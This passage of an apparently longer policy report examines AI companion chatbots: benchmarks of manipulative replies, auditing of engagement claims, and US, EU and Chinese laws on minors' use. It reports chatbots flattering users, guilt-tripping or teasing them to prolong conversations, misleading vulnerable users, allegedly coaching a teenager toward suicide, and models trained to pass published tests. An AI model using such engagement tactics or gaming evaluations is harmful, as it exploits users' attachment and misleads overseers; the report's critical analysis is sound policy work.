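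Those numbers don't describe ordinary use. Experts rated the pressure from simulated users as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they sampled. ImpactBench also tests models without the memory, system prompts and safeguards of finished products, any of which could make a companion app better or worse. Its six-turn conversations can't reproduce months of daily use. The near-total failure rate on soliciting engagement may partly reflect a strict definition that counts friendly questions most people wouldn't mind.

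The automated judge matched the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, which is accurate enough to compare models but not to fine a company over a single reply. On some metrics, the experts barely agreed with one another. A regulator would need to define manipulation before testing for it, and then show that it affects people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a start by measuring both manipulative cues and changes in what people believe and do.

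Companies could also train their models to pass a published test. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from real ChatGPT conversations, guards against this by publishing 969 opening messages and keeping 229 longer conversations secret. It checks replies for flattery, claims of human experience and "engagement hooks" (tactics that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for). Two models released after the public set, xAI's Grok-4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, did best on both sets, so they hadn't just learned the published questions.

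xAI's models went from failing 67.3% of checks to failing 13.8% in 19 months, which suggests that companies can change this behaviour quickly. But a new model can also do worse than its predecessor on some checks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed slightly fewer checks overall than the model before it, but its failure rate rose by 16 percentage points on the check for whether a model makes clear that it is an AI to users who seem to treat it as a person. A regulator would therefore have to repeat the tests with every release.

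She would also have to test the finished product through ordinary-looking accounts, because a company that recognised the testers could serve them a gentler version. Some accounts should belong to invented users who seem lonely or easily led, because otherwise the test would miss a model like the one that misled only 2% of its users.

### Checking what companies claim

Companies sometimes say they don't optimise their chatbots for time spent. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the New York Times that the company watches whether users return, because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

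A company can truthfully deny that it optimises for time spent and still choose between versions of its chatbot by how often people return. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, how often people turned to a chatbot seemed a better sign of dependence than how long each session lasted. Wong's explanation is reasonable but incomplete. People also return to a good dictionary, but HH did well on return rates too, so that measure alone can't distinguish a useful chatbot from a flattering one.

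To verify such a claim, an auditor would need to see which reward signals went into training and how much each counted. She would also need the A/B test results for every candidate version, including those rejected, and the targets managers set for their teams. If she found a goal of 5% more daily users, she would know where to look, though the goal wouldn't prove that anyone tuned the model to reach it.

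Suppose a company chose among four candidate versions at each of 20 launches. If it ignored return rates, it would pick the version with the highest rate about five times by chance. Picking it 15 times would look suspicious, although people also return more to better versions. The auditor would therefore learn most from launches where testers had warned about the version with the highest return rate, as they did with HH, and could count how often the company released it anyway.

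To measure how a new version affects users, which records of decisions don't show, the company could keep a random group on the previous version for a few months. It could then compare the two groups' return rates, late-night use and regret, with separate figures for the heaviest users.

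## Laws on AI companions and how companies have responded

The first American laws on companion chatbots mainly required companies to tell people they were talking to software, suggest breaks and respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Newer laws and proposals restrict what a chatbot may say to a child, how long a child may talk to it, or whether a child may use it at all. Most of these stricter rules haven't taken effect yet, so for now the best guides to how well they will work are their wording and how regulation has worked in older industries.

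### Reminders every three hours

California's first companion law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. A company that knows a user is a minor must tell them that the chatbot is AI. It must repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. Adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. New York requires reminders every three hours for all users, while Connecticut and Washington chose hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

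A company can send a reminder every three hours and lose almost no engagement. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers before the vote, cites an estimate that the average Character.AI user spends about two hours a day on it. Someone who spent those two hours in one sitting would never see the reminder. Washington's hourly reminder would reach that user, but it only has to state that the chatbot is artificial, which most people who download a companion app already know. TikTok's prompt appeared after an hour and cut teenagers' use by only 1.4%, so a reminder after three hours will probably do even less.

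An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users "rewards" at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more, according to a California Assembly analysis from July 2025. Lawmakers had dropped both provisions by September. Late amendments also removed the three-hour reminders for adults, replaced independent audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and some video game chatbots.

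The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support for the bill. It objected that the protections for children applied only if a company had "actual knowledge" of a user's age, which gives companies a reason not to find out. TechNet, a trade association, still thought the bill was too broad. It asked whether a chatbot that runs mock job interviews would count as meeting someone's "social needs", and complained that users could sue over a glitch that delayed a notice.

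The ban on unpredictable rewards would have been hard to apply to a chatbot. A slot machine pays out at distinct moments that an inspector can count, but almost any good chatbot reply can feel rewarding, and nobody knows in advance which will. Losing the ban on encouraging more use probably mattered more, because it would have covered messages urging users to come back tomorrow, regardless of how the model had learned to produce them.

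### What a chatbot may say to a child

According to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) describes a shift that year from disclosure rules towards wider restrictions, including limits on optimising for engagement. Lawmakers in Washington and Oregon have tried to define such limits.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with a minor. Its examples include prompting the user to return for companionship, giving excessive praise to prolong use, building romantic bonds, and simulating loneliness or guilt when the user tries to leave. This text is the House's version, but Hunton's *Washington State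 Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* confirms that the final act kept the rule.

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) revives the idea California abandoned. It forbids giving minors a system of rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time they spend with a chatbot. When a minor wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete an account, it also may not send unsolicited messages of distress, loneliness or abandonment, or otherwise try to arouse guilt or sympathy.

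Oregon's clause on goodbyes could be worse than having no clause. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, companions that hinted they had one more thing to say kept people in the conversation more than twice as long as companions that claimed to need them. The clause clearly forbids claiming to need the user, but it probably allows the hint, which appeals to curiosity rather than guilt or sympathy. A company that trained its model to stop sounding needy, then kept whichever new version held people longest, could end up holding minors longer than before the law.

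Washington's wording handles this better because the techniques it lists are only examples. A court could treat the hint as another such technique, but it would have to find that the hint prolonged an emotional relationship and not just a conversation.

Oregon's rule on rewards has a different weakness because it depends on the company's purpose. A company that chooses between versions of its model by how many people return could say it only wanted a better product. Its internal targets might show otherwise, but a family could demand to see them only after suing.

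Both laws regulate how the chatbot behaves, so testers can check compliance by sending it thousands of messages. But "reasonable measures" doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. If a chatbot guilt-trips minors in 2% of its replies to their goodbyes, the company might argue that its measures were reasonable, even though a million goodbyes would produce 20,000 such replies. Oregon lets people who suffer a loss or injury sue for at least $1,000 per violation. If each of those replies counted as a violation, the company could owe $20 million, but only if every affected family sued and proved a loss or injury.

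A company might also redesign its product so that the law no longer applies. Oregon counts a product as an AI companion only if it remembers users, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A company could stop its chatbot from asking unprompted questions and argue that the law no longer covered it, even if the chatbot still remembered users, flattered them and flirted with them. Manufacturers could similarly avoid the British sugar levy by changing their recipes, but the change to the chatbot might remove very little of the harm.

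The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California and Washington define companions more broadly, by what a system can do. This makes it harder for companies to avoid the law by redesigning a product, but it also extends the law to general assistants that many people use only for work.

The Oregon and Washington laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Idaho and Nebraska laws on 1 July, according to a list by WashU Law.

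### California's time limits and defaults

California has since passed a much stricter law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, for Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him on how to do it.

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), combines usage limits, feature rules and restrictions on what a chatbot may say. From July 2027, companies must by default limit minors to one hour per session and two hours a day. They must also turn off push notifications and "persistent conversational memory", which lets a chatbot use earlier conversations in new ones. Only a parent can loosen these settings, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account.

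The hourly limit may be easy to get around because the law doesn't define a session or say how long a break must last. A child could talk for an hour, wait a minute and start again. The daily limit is harder to get around because it covers all the companion chatbots that one company controls. A child couldn't get another two hours by switching characters, but could by switching to another company's app. If Character.AI's average user really spends two hours a day there, the daily limit wouldn't affect a child who uses it for an average amount of time.

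A company that sells subscriptions has even less to lose from the daily limit, and it could still make the permitted two hours as absorbing as possible.

Turning off memory and notifications may therefore matter more than the time limit. The analysis of SB 243 describes companions that send inactive users messages such as "I miss you". Such a message is more persuasive if the companion also remembers the user's exam or her argument with her mother. If memory and notifications are complements, as in the earlier example, removing both will reduce engagement by more than separate tests of each would indicate.

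Companies could partly restore the effect of memory, at least for older teenagers. The law lets 16- and 17-year-olds continue a stored conversation, as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. A companion app could encourage them to keep one conversation going for months, and the model could then refer back to much of what they had said.

The list of banned replies is longer than Oregon's. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to understand the child in a special way, encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support, or using praise "disproportionate to the context". The list also includes "discouraging the child from taking breaks", which might cover the hint that kept people chatting longest, and nobody would have to prove why the chatbot gave it. "Disproportionate" praise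 will be harder to judge, since experts sometimes disagree about whether a reply is flattering.

Companies can't avoid these duties by not knowing users' ages. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. App developers will receive an age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store. Websites will have to follow rules that the state's attorney general is still finalising, and the draft rejects self-declared ages. Parents' accounts may be the weak point, because the law doesn't say how a company should check that an account belongs to a parent. Many Chinese children got around gaming limits by borrowing a parent's account, and under this law a child could create one herself.

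### Penalties and audits under Adam's Law

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that carelessly failed to apply the limits to 10,000 children could owe up to $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but if the harm is emotional, they must show serious distress. These penalties give companies good reason to apply the limits properly, but the amount doesn't depend on how long the children used the product.

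Companies must also assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. This requirement would presumably have applied to an update as far-reaching as the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The assessment covers harms such as physical injury, severe psychological harm and invasion of privacy, but it doesn't count longer use as a harm in itself. A company could therefore complete it without checking whether children talk longer to the new version.

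Established chatbots do not need independent audits until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. That exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, including some with the strongest reasons to encourage attachment. The full audit reports stay confidential, but companies must publish summaries.

Companies must also test whether children and parents can find and use the controls, by 2028 and every two years after that. This requirement addresses a problem auditors found on social media, where many safety features were too hard for children to find. Parents could still decide not to use a control they can easily find, but the strictest settings will be on by default.

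As written, Adam's Law would also leave California without compulsory break reminders for six months. It repeals SB 243's protections for minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of the new ones don't start until 1 July. Companies will probably keep their existing reminders, since removing them would gain little and look bad.

None of these four laws makes companies report how long minors talk to chatbots. Oregon and Washington require them to publish the number of times they refer users to crisis services, and SB 243 requires similar reports to the state from July 2027. Those figures may help with suicide prevention, but they can't show whether a ban on guilt-tripping reduced use or whether use rose again with the next model. A rule comparable to Britain's reporting requirements for gambling would make companies report minors' daily minutes, late-night use and return rates before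 and after each major update.

### Keeping children away from companions

A company can avoid most of Adam's Law by excluding minors. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18. Exempt companies must still check ages and publish how they do it. A 15-year-old who gets past those checks gets the adult version, with no time limit and with memory switched on. As with Brazil's loot boxes, a company loses less by banning minors if its age checks are weak.

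California's legislature had tried to restrict access more directly in 2025. AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual conversations, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025). Newsom vetoed it because he feared it might amount to a complete ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, because a model that writes freely can foreseeably produce almost anything if users push it hard enough. Adam's Law avoids this problem by requiring companies to take reasonable measures instead of guaranteeing an outcome.

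Strict rules for one product can also push children towards another. On the day he signed Adam's Law, Newsom signed a law that makes social media companies either stop offering under-16s features such as infinite scroll and autoplay or keep under-16s off the platform. The Electronic Frontier Foundation thinks this would in effect ban under-16s from social media, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. If it does, a 14-year-old who lost access to social media could still talk to a chatbot for two hours a day. Australian surveys found no such shift in the first months of that country's social media ban, but most of the children surveyed still had social media.

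Europe has so far regulated chatbots less clearly than social networks. MLex's *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* describes them as a grey area under both the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. The proposed EU KIDS Act would cover them explicitly. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* lists protecting minors from risky AI systems among its aims. Stanciuc reports that the draft would switch off AI companions for minors by default.

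The effect of switching AI companions off for children would depend largely on who could switch them back on. If a child could do it in the settings menu, they might have the companion back within a minute. If only a parent could, the rule would work much like an access limit and would need the same reliable age and custody checks. A European Parliament committee has called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

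Either approach has to separate companions from other chatbots. A company could switch off a character called Luna and leave its general assistant on, which might run on the same model, and a lonely girl could ask the assistant to be her friend. A company can't avoid an access rule by adjusting the tone of a product the rule clearly covers, but it could avoid the rule by relabelling the product as a homework helper or a storytelling game. Relabelling would be less useful under California's definition, which depends on what the chatbot can do.

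### Protecting adults

Most American restrictions on manipulative replies protect only minors. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would go further for adults. 张 reports that it would give users the right to switch off AI features that simulate a relationship to encourage continued interaction.

An off switch is easier to imagine for autoplay than for a companion's simulated relationship. Autoplay is a separate function, and a video still plays without it. The simulated relationship is most of what a companion app sells, and it runs through the whole conversation. A company could offer a switch that removed pet names and messages such as "I missed you" but kept the constant agreement and follow-up questions. It could then claim the relationship was off, and an inspector would have to compare many conversations in both modes to find out what had changed. Few people who wanted a companion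 would use the switch anyway, and those most attached might be the least willing.

The switch could be more useful on a general assistant, because someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may be glad to turn off a chatty personality and would still get that help. Regulators could make it even more useful by requiring the plain mode to be the default on products that people use mainly for work or study.

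In December 2025, China's internet regulator published broader draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and easy ways to leave a companion. It also prohibited companies from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

Users can ignore the two-hour reminder, as they can other reminders. The rule on design goals covers many more ways of holding attention, including ones not yet invented, but like Oregon's rule on rewards, it depends on what the company aimed for, and a company can produce dependence without aiming to. An outcome duty would work better here, because the regulator could ask whether heavy users were becoming more dependent and wouldn't have to establish what the company intended. The draft moved some way towards this by requiring companies to watch for signs of dependence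 and intervene.

### What companies changed

The largest change to a companion product came before any of the stricter laws. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. It replaced the chats with formats such as Stories, interactive fiction in which the user's choices shape the plot.

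SB 243, which Newsom had signed that month, required only disclosures, reminders, limits on sexual content and a suicide protocol, so it did not oblige Character.AI to end the chats. But the company faced wrongful death lawsuits, including one over Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become attached to one of its characters, and American lawmakers were discussing bans. The threat of liability and stricter rules therefore probably influenced the decision more than the reminder requirement did, although bad publicity may also have mattered.

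OpenAI mostly added controls. It introduced reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025 and parental controls that September. Parents who linked their account to a teenager's could set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable or turn off its memory. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out software that estimates whether a user is under 18 and gives likely minors a more restricted version. The restricted version protects teenagers whose parents set no controls, but it mainly limits what ChatGPT will discuss, not how long they can use it. Adam's Law will require OpenAI to turn off memory and cap time for every minor unless their parents choose otherwise.

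Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use its general assistant. The suspension was a real restriction, but it also shows that a company can withdraw a companion and still keep young users talking to another of its chatbots.

Replika's experience suggests that adults may resist such changes. In February 2023, soon after Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, the company removed erotic role-play. Many users protested that their companions had become cold and unfamiliar. The next month, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February. A company can quickly change how a companion behaves for everyone, but users' attachment gives the company a commercial reason to reverse the change, as OpenAI also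 found when it retired GPT-4o.

Elon Musk's company xAI instead launched animated companions for its chatbot Grok in July 2025, including one with an affection score that tracked her relationship with the user. Regulators can target a score like this much more easily than a model's tone. If a minor used the companion, Oregon's ban on reward systems would presumably apply. But xAI could remove the score and keep a character that became warmer as the conversation went on.

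### Whether the replacements are safer

Companies argue that such changes let young people keep what is useful about AI. Forlini reports that OpenAI told California lawmakers that ChatGPT differs from social media because it has no continuous scroll, and that most teenagers use it for specific projects, according to company data. Lecher reports that OpenAI supported Adam's Law, saying the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools".

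The argument about projects is better than the one about scrolling, since a chatbot can prolong a conversation without a feed. If most teenagers do use ChatGPT briefly for schoolwork, a two-hour limit will barely affect them, and OpenAI gave up little by supporting it. The most important figures are those for the minority who talk to it for hours, which an average across all teenagers would hide.

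Character.AI can make a stronger case for Stories. A story gives the user a plot and choices instead of a character that seems to know her, and it can end. She is less likely to confide in it or feel responsible for a character's happiness. Even if she spends as long on stories as she did on chats, she may be better off.

But fiction can also hold attention, for example by ending a chapter just before the murderer is named and then offering the next one. Appeals to curiosity also kept people talking longest after they had said goodbye, and none of the bans on romance, guilt or claims of sentience would prohibit them. Some teenagers may also have left for companion apps with fewer safeguards, and Character.AI's own figures wouldn't show this.

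Character.AI could have tested whether the replacement was safer by ending the chats a few weeks earlier for a random group and letting researchers follow both groups across apps. Companies that have to apply California's limits by July 2027 still have time to start with a random group of users.
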